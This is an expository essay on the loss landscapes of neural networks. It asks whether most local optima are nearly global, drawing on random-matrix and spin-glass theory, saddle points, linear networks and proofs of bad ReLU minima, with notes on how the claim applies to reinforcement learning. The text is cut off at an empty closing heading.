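# Are most local optima of neural network training close to the global optimum, and when does this fail in reinforcement learning?

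## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training is the search for parameter values that make the network do its task well. In supervised learning, people supply example inputs with the outputs they want, and they measure success by the *loss*, which is the network's average error over those examples. The *global optimum* is the lowest loss that any parameter setting achieves.

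Nearly all training methods use some form of gradient descent to look for parameters with low loss. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The method moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, then computes the gradient again and repeats. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, compare the loss to a hilly landscape over the space of weights.

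At best, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a *local optimum*, a parameter setting that no small change improves, though a better setting may exist elsewhere. Ma (2021) points out in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* that finding the global minimum is NP-hard in the worst case, even for polynomials of degree four. This means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a local minimum is also NP-hard in the worst case. Yet people routinely train large networks to very low loss.

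The usual explanation is that it hardly matters which local optimum training reaches. Ma reports as a hypothesis that "most of the local minima of the practically-used objectives are approximately global minima". (An objective is the quantity training minimises or maximises.) Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, cite Ma for this idea but call it a "popular consensus with theoretical justifications", which is a stronger claim than Ma makes. Ma proves the property for a handful of simpler problems, such as principal component analysis, and only surveys partial results for neural networks. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) reviewed the theory for neural networks in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* and judged that a fully satisfying answer was still missing.

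Zhou and colleagues add that the assumption can be "problematic" in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, because different local optima can be substantially different strategies. Whether this contradicts Ma's hypothesis depends on what "most" and "approximately" mean.

### Minima, saddle points and basins

A loss with one parameter, L(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32, illustrates most of the terms needed. From left to right, the curve falls to a shallow valley at x = −1, where the loss is 27, and rises to a hilltop at x = 0, where it is 32. It then falls to a deep valley at x = 2, where the loss is 0, and rises from there on. All three points are *stationary points* because the slope there is zero. The deep valley is the global minimum. The shallow one is a *bad local optimum* (many papers write "spurious" or "sub-optimal") because every small step from it increases the loss,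 although its loss is far above the global minimum.

Gradient descent with small steps ends at −1 from any start left of zero and at 2 from any start right of zero. Those two sets of starting points are the *basins* of the two minima. Basins depend on the method as well as the curve, since a method with larger steps might jump over the hill.

With more parameters, curvature differs by direction. The eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of all second derivatives, give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends up and negative where it bends down. A *saddle point* is a stationary point from which some small changes improve the objective and others worsen it. Sun and colleagues use a network of two weights in a row, with loss (vw − 1)². It has a saddle point at v = w = 0, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Raising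 both weights together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. The global minima are all the pairs whose product is 1, and there are no other local minima, even though the surface is not convex (not a single bowl).

A local minimum must have a zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues, but a point can meet both conditions without being a local minimum. Ma gives the example x₁² + x₂³. At the origin its gradient is zero and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, yet making x₂ slightly negative lowers the function. Where the curvature is zero, higher derivatives determine whether the point is a minimum. Theorists often exclude such cases by assuming a *strict saddle* property, under which every saddle point has at least one direction of clearly negative curvature. Stochastic gradient descent and several other methods can then find a local minimum in polynomial time.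 Ma stresses that a function with no bad local minima can still be hard to optimise efficiently if it lacks the strict saddle property. Good minima are therefore only part of an explanation of why training works.

Training can also stall on a *plateau*, a region where the gradient is so small that the parameters barely move although the loss is still high. Sun and colleagues separate this from the problem of bad minima by splitting the final shortfall in two. Let F be the loss, ŵ the parameters when training stops, w∞ the parameters the run would converge to given unlimited time, and F* the lowest possible loss. Then

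F(ŵ) − F* = [F(ŵ) − F(w∞)] + [F(w∞) − F*].

The hypothesis about local minima concerns the second bracket. A run that is still moving slowly across a plateau has a large first bracket, and an observer who sees only the high loss cannot tell which bracket accounts for it. Neither bracket measures *generalisation*, the network's performance on inputs outside the training set.

### Policies and returns

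In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being given the correct outputs. In each *state*, the agent takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. A robot's state might be the position of its joints, its action a set of motor commands, and its reward the distance it has just covered. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and is usually a neural network with parameters θ. One run of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

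The *return* is the total reward over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Training maximises its expected value,

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. The signs are thus opposite: training lowers a loss and raises a return. A bad local optimum of a loss is a valley floor well above the lowest one, and a bad local optimum of a return is a hilltop well below the highest. Multiplying an objective by −1 turns one into the other, so saddle points, basins and plateaus carry over unchanged.

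The *policy gradient* is the gradient of J with respect to θ, and policy gradient methods climb it. In its simplest form it is

∇J(θ) = E[R · Σₜ ∇ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)],

where R is the return of the whole trajectory and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. In practice, the agent tries things out, and training then shifts probability towards the actions in trajectories with high returns. The average is over the policy's own trajectories, so a change of parameters changes the data as well. In supervised learning the examples stay put. How widely a policy samples depends on its *policy entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions, which is zero when one action is certain.

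In a game with several learning agents, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several Nash equilibria with very different returns.

The claim is also easier to check in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so a network that fits its training data perfectly has reached a global minimum. Ma notes that we can no longer be certain of this when the objective includes a regularisation term, such as a penalty on large weights, because the lowest achievable value is then unknown. In reinforcement learning, the best achievable return is usually unknown. When the return stops rising, we cannot tell from the training curve alone whether the policy is the best possible or a poor one.

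### Absent, rare or avoided

The claim has at least three readings, and they need different evidence.

The strongest reading of the claim is that every local minimum is global. Sun and colleagues describe this as the field's initial hypothesis. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions. A single counterexample refutes this reading for a given class of networks, and *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) provides several, using datasets built to produce a strongly sub-optimal minimum. Because these datasets were specially built, they don't show how often ordinary data cause the same problem.

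A weaker reading, closest to Ma's "most", is that bad minima exist but are rare. Rarity is hard to measure by counting minima when they form continuous curves, as the pairs with vw = 1 do. One can instead measure the volume of parameter space around them, or the probability that a random start lies in a bad basin. These measures can give different answers. In the one-parameter curve above, half of the minima are bad, but only a quarter of starting points spread evenly between −1 and 3 lead to the bad one.

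Bad minima may also be common but not reached by training. Sun and colleagues list this as a second hypothesis, which theorists turned to after finding that wide networks can have sub-optimal minima. It concerns the training method and starting point as much as the landscape. It also fails for some data. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) cites earlier constructions in which even a single neuron has many bad minima, and the probability of starting in one of their basins becomes very high as the number of dimensions grows.

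Successful training runs are direct evidence only that training avoids bad minima, because the loss landscape could be full of bad minima that ordinary runs never reach.

### Close in value, in parameters or in behaviour

"Approximately global" is similarly ambiguous. In Ma's hypothesis, it means that the *value* of the loss at the local minimum is nearly as low as at the global one.

Closeness in *parameters* is separate from closeness in loss, and equally good solutions are often far apart. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are both global minima and compute the same function, yet they lie about 99 units apart. Ordinary networks also have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs, so a network's good solutions have many distant copies.

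Closeness in *behaviour* means that two networks give similar outputs, or that two policies act alike. Solutions with equal value can still behave differently. Ma reports that different training algorithms apparently converge to essentially different global minima of the same objective, and that these minima differ in how well they generalise. Similarly, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left may earn the same return as one that passes it on the right. Researchers must also choose how finely to measure behaviour. Zhou and colleagues score the difference between two policies by how improbable one policy's actions are under the other, but they acknowledge that such a score may respond to changes in action too slight to see and miss differences in strategy.

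The consensus and its critics disagree less once we separate value from behaviour. The consensus is that most local optima are close to the global optimum in value, while critics object that local optima in reinforcement learning are different strategies, which is a claim about behaviour. Both can be true, and refuting the claim about value would require separate evidence that policy optimisation ends at local optima whose return is clearly below the best available.

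### From the 1980s to 2015

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, introduced many researchers to back-propagation, the procedure that computes the gradient layer by layer. They called local minima its most obvious drawback, but said that in their experience networks very rarely got stuck in minima significantly worse than the global one. They had seen this happen only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and suggested that a few more connections add dimensions to weight space that provide paths around the barriers. A network with these extra connections is *over-parameterised* in the sense that it has more parameters than the task needs. The same word often describes a network with more parameters than training examples, which is a much stronger condition.

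In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, quoted by Sun and colleagues, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained that researchers spoke as though getting trapped in a local optimum were rarely serious. They conjectured that the problem would become increasingly intractable as the number of inputs grew. In 1995, *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, by Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, proved that one neuron with a logistic (S-shaped) output and squared error can have ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima, where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs and the brackets mean rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs each are enough for 25. But the construction needs examples that the neuron cannot fit exactly. If some weight setting fits them all, every minimum is global. Replacing squared error with the entropic loss makes the surface convex whether or not the neuron can fit the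 data.

Yann LeCun and colleagues recall that by the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had abandoned neural networks, partly because it believed gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima. In a 2007 chapter quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio still wrote that training from random starting points often appears to get trapped in poor minima or plateaus, especially in narrow networks.

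Eight years later, in 2015, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote with Geoffrey Hinton that poor local minima are rarely a problem with large networks. In between, Dauphin and colleagues had argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points are the deeper difficulty in high dimensions. The 2015 view rests on the observation that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality, whatever the initial conditions. This is evidence about where training ends and how good the result is, but it does not show that bad minima are absent or that the solutions are close to the global optimum. Every run could fall short by the same amount, and only a loss near its known lower bound rules that out. LeCun and colleagues explained the agreement between runs by the geometry of the loss landscape. They said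 that it contains an enormous number of saddle points with only a few downward directions, and that almost all of these have very similar loss, so it makes little difference which of them stops a run.

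## Why large networks might have few bad minima

By 2015, researchers were using the geometry of high-dimensional surfaces to explain why different training runs gave similar results. The argument starts by counting directions on such a surface, and physicists had already worked out much of the geometry while studying glassy materials and string theory.

### From coin flips to random matrices

A stationary point with no flat directions is a minimum only if the loss surface curves upward in every direction. A network with N parameters has N perpendicular directions, one for each eigenvalue of the Hessian. Suppose each eigenvalue were positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. With two parameters, a quarter of all stationary points would be minima. With 100 parameters, the share would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, and many networks have millions of parameters.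 Almost every stationary point in such networks would be a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in at least one direction.

But the eigenvalues are not independent, because they all come from the same matrix. Even in the standard random model, a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the eigenvalues repel one another. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, treat them as electric charges on a line that repel each other while a spring-like force pulls each towards zero. In a large matrix, the charges settle into a semicircular density around zero, with half of them on each side. For every eigenvalue to be positive, all the charges must be on the right half of the line, which their repulsion makes extremely improbable. The probability falls as exp(−0.275N²), whereas the exponent in the coin-flip estimate is only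 proportional to N. For one, two and three dimensions, the exact probabilities are 0.5, 0.146 and 0.025, compared with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for coin flips. At N = 100, the formula gives roughly 10⁻¹¹⁹³.

This correction makes minima even rarer, but it goes too far, because the Hessian at a stationary point is not a purely random matrix either. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) studies random Gaussian landscapes, which are surfaces whose heights vary randomly but smoothly. Where such a surface is unusually low, it tends to curve upward. The eigenvalues at a stationary point still form a semicircle, but the whole semicircle can shift left or right. A shift that makes every eigenvalue positive is far more likely than all the eigenvalues of an unshifted semicircle being squeezed above zero. The share of stationary points that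 are minima therefore falls only as exp(−Nψ), where ψ depends on how the surface's heights are correlated. The coin-flip answer has the same form, but for a different reason.

The sliding semicircle also links the height of a stationary point to its number of downward directions. At average height the semicircle is centred at zero, so half the directions lead down. At lower heights the semicircle is further right, so fewer directions lead down. Below a threshold height it lies entirely to the right of zero, and nearly all stationary points are minima. Just above the threshold, Bray and Dean's formula gives the share of downward directions as about 0.6 × d^(3/2), where d is height rescaled to be 0 at the threshold and 1 at average height. At d = 0.1 the share is about 1.9%, or about 19,000 directions in a landscape with a million parameters.

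Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014) concluded in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* that any local minimum of such a landscape has an error extremely close to that of the global minimum. Bray and Dean's formulas support the weaker claim that most minima lie at one characteristic height, whatever the size of the region. The expected number of stationary points at every height grows with the region's volume, so a larger region contains rarer, deeper minima, which widens the gap between the typical minimum and the best one. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) find three regimes for a broad class of these landscapes, depending on how fast the volume grows with dimension. Only one regime has stationary points arranged in layers, with more downward directions at greater heights.

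### Looking for saddle points in small networks

Although neural network losses are not random Gaussian surfaces, Dauphin and colleagues conjectured in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that their high-error stationary points are also almost always saddle points, surrounded by plateaus that slow training and look like local minima. They tested this on small networks trained to classify MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels.

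The test requires finding saddle points. Gradient descent is poorly suited to this because it moves away from them, whereas Newton's method moves towards them, which is normally a defect. Newton's method divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, which takes it to the stationary point of a local quadratic approximation. Where the eigenvalue is negative, the division reverses the step, so the method climbs towards the saddle point.

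For MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches for stationary points. Half started from random weights, and half started from points made by adding a little random noise to parameters that 20 training runs had passed through. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks from different starting points for between 10 and 300 passes through the data, then used Newton's method to find a nearby stationary point. On both datasets, stationary points with higher error had a larger share of directions in which the error decreases, and the points lay close to a curve.

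The match with the theory was only qualitative. The eigenvalues shifted left as the error rose, as in a Gaussian landscape, but they did not form a semicircle. Many were near zero, so even the low stationary points had many almost flat directions. The searches didn't sample all stationary points evenly, since many began along training paths. Bray and Dean had warned that a similar practice in simulations of glasses, letting the system settle before searching nearby, may bias which points are found. The rising curve also does not show that its lower end is near the global minimum.

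Dauphin and colleagues also built an optimiser, *saddle-free Newton*, that divides each component of the gradient by the absolute value of the matching eigenvalue and so keeps moving downhill. On the smallest networks it did about as well as stochastic gradient descent and a standard variant of Newton's method, and its advantage grew with network size. In a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton from that point reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. This suggests that the first run had stalled on a plateau rather than in a bad local minimum, although an optimiser that takes larger steps might also jump out of a shallow basin.

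### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues had shown a resemblance but had not derived it. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) tried to derive it by turning a network into a *spherical spin glass*, a physicists' model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out the stationary points of that model.

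Their network has one output and uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. We can write the output of such a network exactly as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each active path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along it, and a path is inactive if any unit on it outputs zero. With H layers of weights, each term contains a product of H weights. To get from this sum to a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues made the following assumptions:

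1. Each path has its own independent Gaussian input. In a real network, one input feeds many paths.
2. Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which paths are active.
3. The network has so much redundancy that a small set of distinct weight values can replace all its weights with little loss of accuracy.
4. Those distinct weights are spread evenly over the network, so that every possible product of H of them appears equally often.
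5. The average squared weight is fixed, which confines the weights to the surface of a sphere.
6. The loss is either the absolute error or the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, simplified so that it depends linearly on the output. For the hinge loss, this means replacing the step that sets negative values to zero with an independent coin flip.

For three layers of weights, the loss then becomes, apart from constants,

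L(w) = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ,

where Λ is the number of distinct weights, each index runs from 1 to Λ, and the X's are independent Gaussian random numbers. This is the energy of a spin glass.

The assumptions remove the correct labels from the part of the loss that depends on the weights, so the model is the same whether the labels follow a pattern or are random. The redundancy assumption is also stronger than the evidence for it. Choromanska and colleagues cite a finding that up to 95% of a network's parameters can be redundant, and in their own check, restricting the weights to three values lowered accuracy by less than 2.5%. But their derivation sets Λ to the H-th root of the number of paths. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths, so Λ is 63, and more than 99% of the weights would have to be redundant.

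### The band of low minima

The theorems come from *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, 2010). In the spin-glass model, a random point has an energy near zero, and the global minimum lies near −E₀Λ for some constant E₀. A threshold lies a little above the global minimum, at −E∞Λ, where E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H). When Λ is large, all the local minima lie between these two levels with overwhelming probability. The probability that even one minimum lies a fixed distance above this band (measured per weight) falls at least as fast as exp(−cΛ²) for some positive c, and the probability that one lies below it falls exponentially in Λ.

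Stationary points inside the band form layers. The lowest layer contains only minima, and the next contains minima and saddle points with one downward direction. The layer above that also contains saddle points with two downward directions, and so on. Above the band, the number of downward directions at a stationary point grows without limit as Λ grows.

The band widens with depth H, so its minima can be further from the global minimum in deeper networks. For H = 3, the equations of Auffinger and colleagues give E₀ ≈ 1.657 and E∞ ≈ 1.633, so even a minimum at the top of the band achieves 98.5% of the possible drop from a random starting point. For H = 10, the same calculation gives 89%.

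Most of these results concern the *average* number of stationary points over many random landscapes, which a few unusual landscapes can dominate. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) stresses that the average need not describe a typical landscape, though a later theorem covers typical counts within the band for the version of the model used here. This problem matters less for showing that bad minima are absent, because if the average number of minima above the band is tiny, nearly every landscape has none.

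Choromanska and colleagues compared the model with simulations. For spin glasses with Λ from 25 to 500, they ran stochastic gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points at each size. Small systems often ended at poor minima, while larger ones ended in a narrower range around the threshold. They also trained 1,000 networks on 10 × 10 MNIST images, using one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units. Final losses also varied less as the networks grew. They checked the Hessian for networks of up to 100 units and found that the solutions were minima or saddle points where only about 1% of directions led down.

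The network results resemble the theory's predictions but are a weak test of them. The theory is about training loss, whereas the plots show test loss, the loss on new examples. Choromanska and colleagues also rescaled the results so that networks of different sizes had about the same average. The plots can therefore show that large networks end up with similar losses, but not that those losses are near the global minimum. The networks also had one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, which makes their counterpart the spin glass with H = 2. In this case, which Auffinger and colleagues call "rather trivial", the energy is a quadratic form on a sphere with just two minima, a point and its opposite. Both are global, so the band that is supposed to explain the results has zero width.

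### Is the global minimum worth finding?

Choromanska and colleagues added that looking for the exact global minimum is pointless in practice because that minimum often *overfits*, meaning the network does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. They supported this with the correlation between training loss and test loss across the solutions they found, which fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. In the larger networks, then, a slightly lower training loss was a weaker sign of better performance on new images.

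This is a reason not to spend much effort choosing between solutions that are already good. Choromanska and colleagues did not show that any run had reached the global minimum, so the result is not evidence that the global minimum overfits. The correlation would also tend to fall simply because the training losses of large networks lie closer together, which leaves less variation to predict from. There may also be no single global minimum. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that a network with more parameters than training examples often has infinitely many global minima, some of which generalise very poorly.

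### How much depends on the assumptions

Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, asked whether the result depends on ReLUs. ReLU is one example of an activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. They approximated other activation functions with straight-line pieces and repeated the derivation under similar assumptions. This added a non-random term to the spin glass, but the numbers of stationary points still grew at the same exponential rates. The activation function affected only a finer correction to the counts.

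Baskerville and colleagues see this as both a strength and a weakness. It shows that the original result did not depend on using ReLUs. But the theory misses something if its predictions are almost the same for every activation function, because the choice can greatly affect how well real networks train.

They also tested the assumption that units switch on and off independently of the data. If it held, every ReLU unit would be active on about the same share of inputs, and every input would activate about the same share of units. They measured both shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, using MNIST digits and random noise. The share of units that an input activated was usually quite stable across inputs. The share of inputs that activated a unit varied widely from unit to unit in most cases, and the assumption generally looked more plausible before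 training than after. Other studies they cite found Hessians with a few very large eigenvalues and many near zero, a distribution far from a semicircle.

These failures do not prove that real networks have bad minima. Baskerville and colleagues note that physicists often learn from unrealistic models. A property can also hold under weaker assumptions than those used to prove it. But the theorems about spin glasses are not proofs about real networks. E and colleagues describe the link between the two as a suggestion backed by numerical evidence.

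### Training looks for minima

Even if the coin-flip calculation gave the right count of stationary points, it would not show where training ends. Gradient descent moves downhill and, given enough time, usually stops at a minimum, even if minima are rare among stationary points. Whether that minimum is likely to be bad depends on how many of the minima are bad and how large their basins are, which the calculation doesn't estimate.

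Even when minima are a tiny fraction of the stationary points, gradient descent can end at a bad minimum nearly every time. Take the one-parameter curve from the previous section, which has a shallow valley at −1 (loss 27), a hilltop at 0 and a deep valley at 2 (loss 0), and add up 100 copies, one for each parameter, to build a loss with 100 parameters. At a stationary point, every parameter is at −1, 0 or 2, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ stationary points. At a minimum, every parameter is at −1 or 2, so only 2¹⁰⁰ of the stationary points, or about 2.5 in 10¹⁸, are minima. Gradient descent with small steps still reaches a minimum from almost every starting point. If each parameter starts at a random value between −1 and 3, about 25 of them end in the shallow valley, for a total loss of around 675. The global minimum has a loss of 0, and the chance of reaching it is about 3 in 10¹³.

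This landscape also has the pattern that Dauphin and colleagues found. On average, stationary points with more downward directions have a higher loss, because more of their parameters are at local maxima. But even the average minimum has a high loss of 1,350. Real networks do not split into separate one-parameter problems like this, so the example is not evidence that their minima are bad. It does show that minima can be bad even when they are scarce and loss tends to rise with the number of downward directions.

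The best reply is that the spin-glass result almost rules out any minimum above the band, and does not rely on minima being rare. If every minimum is good, the basin a run starts in makes no difference to the final loss. This reply fails for the sum of 100 curves, because that landscape has minima at many heights. So the objection defeats the coin-flip argument but not the spin-glass argument, which depends instead on how closely real losses resemble the spin-glass model.

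A weaker reply is that bad minima may exist, but their basins are small enough for random starts to miss them. This would be consistent with the small networks that researchers have built to have bad minima. Because the claim is about probabilities, repeated training runs can test it directly, as Choromanska and colleagues did on a small scale. Both replies assume that training reaches a minimum. Baskerville and colleagues question whether the spin-glass results matter for gradient methods that run for a realistic length of time, and cite some evidence that they do not.

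## Networks for which the claim is proved or refuted

The spin-glass argument relies on assumptions that real networks don't meet. We can analyze some simpler problems without such assumptions by finding every stationary point and checking what kind it is.

### A loss with five stationary points

Ma starts with principal component analysis, which approximates a matrix by a simpler one. In the smallest version, the given matrix M is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the approximation is xxᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. The loss is half the squared distance between the two,

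g(x) = ½‖M − xxᵀ‖².

If M is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, this becomes

g(x) = ½[(2 − x₁²)² + (1 − x₂²)² + 2x₁²x₂²].

The gradient is 2(‖x‖²x − Mx), which is zero only where Mx = ‖x‖²x. So x must be either zero or an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. Five points satisfy this condition, and the Hessian, 2(2xxᵀ − M + ‖x‖²I), determines whether each is a minimum, maximum or saddle point.

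| Stationary point | Loss | Curvature along x₁ | Curvature along x₂ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | −4 | −2 | local maximum |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | −2 | 4 | saddle point |
| (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0) | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | global minimum |

The lowest loss is 0.5 rather than zero because no matrix of the form xxᵀ can match both entries. The same reasoning works in any dimension. At an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ below the largest eigenvalue λ₁, the curvature towards the top eigenvector is 2(λ − λ₁), which is negative. So only top eigenvectors can be minima, and they are all global minima.

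Ma proves similar results for three other problems. One is matrix completion, where we see only a random sample of M's entries. All local minima within a suitable region are close to the true answer, provided that no entry of the true vector is too large. Another is a form of tensor decomposition that reduces to maximising the sum of xᵢ⁴ over vectors of length one. Every stationary point has s nonzero entries of equal magnitude, and the sum there equals 1/s. Only the points with s = 1 are local maxima, so every local maximum is global.

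The third problem is a single neuron with a smooth, strictly increasing output. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed that such a neuron can have exponentially many local minima. Ma shows that if the labels come from a neuron of the same kind plus noise, the average loss over the whole data distribution has just one local minimum. With enough examples, all stationary points of the training loss among weights of bounded size are near that minimum. The two results are compatible because Auer and colleagues chose examples that no setting of the neuron could fit.

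### Linear networks and flat saddle points

Ma uses a quantitative version of the strict saddle property to turn good minima into a guarantee about training. At every point, the gradient must have length at least α, some direction must have curvature −β or lower, or a local minimum must lie within distance γ. Stochastic gradient descent can then find a local minimum in time polynomial in the number of parameters and in 1/α, 1/β and 1/γ. In the matrix example, the saddle points have a curvature of −2 in one direction. If the entries of M were 2 and 1.99, this curvature would be −0.02, and the guaranteed time would be much longer.

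Deep linear networks are an example of the case where β is zero. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, which makes its loss non-convex in the weights. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that some two-layer linear networks have no bad local minima. Kawaguchi extended this to linear networks of any depth with squared error, proving that every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle point. But Ma notes that some of these saddle points are not strict.

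The simplest case has one weight per layer and loss (w₁w₂⋯w_H − 1)². With two layers, the Hessian at the origin has an eigenvalue of −2, so gradient descent moves away from the origin quickly. With three or more, every second derivative there is zero. If all the weights start at 0.01 and follow gradient descent in continuous time, they reach 0.5 after about 2 units of time with two layers, 49 with three and 6 × 10¹⁴ with ten. None of these losses has a bad local minimum, but the ten-layer run would look permanently stuck.

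Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that every path through the network switches on at random, with the same probability regardless of input or weights. Choromanska and colleagues had made the same assumption for their spin-glass model. Averaging over this randomness gives a linear network, up to a constant factor, and the theorem applies to that average. A real ReLU network is nonlinear because different inputs switch on different units, and the extended theorem leaves this out.

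### Bad minima on ordinary data

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that the result for linear networks does not hold when the activation function is even slightly nonlinear. They considered networks with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units, one output and squared error. If the training inputs are all different and no linear function fits the data perfectly, as is the case for nearly every real dataset, the network has infinitely many bad local minima.

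Suppose a network with two ReLU units is trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with desired outputs 1, 0 and 1. It can fit these exactly, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x. The best straight line is flat at height 2/3, and its loss, half the summed squared error, is 1/3. The network can compute this line if both units have biases large enough to keep them active on all three inputs and the other weights are chosen to match. After any small enough change to the parameters, both units are still active, so the network still computes a straight line and its loss can't fall below 1/3. The network is therefore at a local minimum with a loss of 1/3, while the global minimum is zero.

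Such minima come in infinite families because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The argument also works for an activation with slope 1 on one side of zero and 1.001 on the other. For smoother activations, including the sigmoid and tanh, Yun and colleagues show that a small network also has a bad local minimum on a dataset it can fit perfectly.

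These minima can be very bad, since their loss equals that of linear regression. However, the theorem does not establish how often training ends at one. They are also not *strict* minima, because some nearby points have equal loss. Yun and colleagues cite a result that rules out strict bad minima once the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. In networks that wide, a path along which the loss never increases leads from any point to the global minimum, although it may begin with a flat stretch where the gradient does not indicate which direction to take.

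Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed bad local minima for deep networks with sigmoid units. These minima belong to connected flat sets that can be escaped along a path on which the loss never increases. For extremely wide networks whose layers narrow after the widest one, they proved that every bad local minimum is of this kind.

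### Minima that training does reach

Researchers often study the minima that training reaches by training a *student* network to match the outputs of a *teacher* network. When the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, the lowest possible loss is zero, so any local minimum with positive loss is bad.

Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied this setting in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Each network outputs the sum of its ReLU units. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and the loss is the exact average over all inputs, as if the student had unlimited data. Safran and Shamir proved that this problem has bad local minima when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 units, although several researchers had hoped to prove that it has none.

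Nobody had a formula for the stationary points, so they used a computer-assisted proof. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was tiny, then used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to bound three quantities at the final point w: the gradient's length (at most ε), the smallest Hessian eigenvalue (at least λ, which is positive) and the size of the third derivatives nearby (at most B). At distance t from w in any direction, the loss is then at least

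F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, the last three terms have a positive sum at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside. A final check rules out a loss of zero anywhere inside the sphere. In every verified case, the minimum was less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ from the point where gradient descent stopped.

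In 1,000 runs at each size, 0.3% ended at a bad minimum with 6 units, 34.6% with 10, and 94% with 20. Randomly chosen weight vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so nearly all teacher networks of these sizes produce bad minima.

This refutes the idea that every local minimum is global and, for the larger students, that training avoids the bad ones. It is weaker evidence against Ma's hypothesis that most local minima are *approximately* global. With 17 units, the bad minima had an average loss of 0.027, while a direct calculation gives about 2.9 for the best constant guess and 0.77 for the best straight-line fit. A student stuck at a typical bad minimum therefore has about 1% of the loss of a constant guess. These minima are common but fairly good. The minima of Yun and colleagues are poor, and it is not known how common they are.

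### Units that point the wrong way

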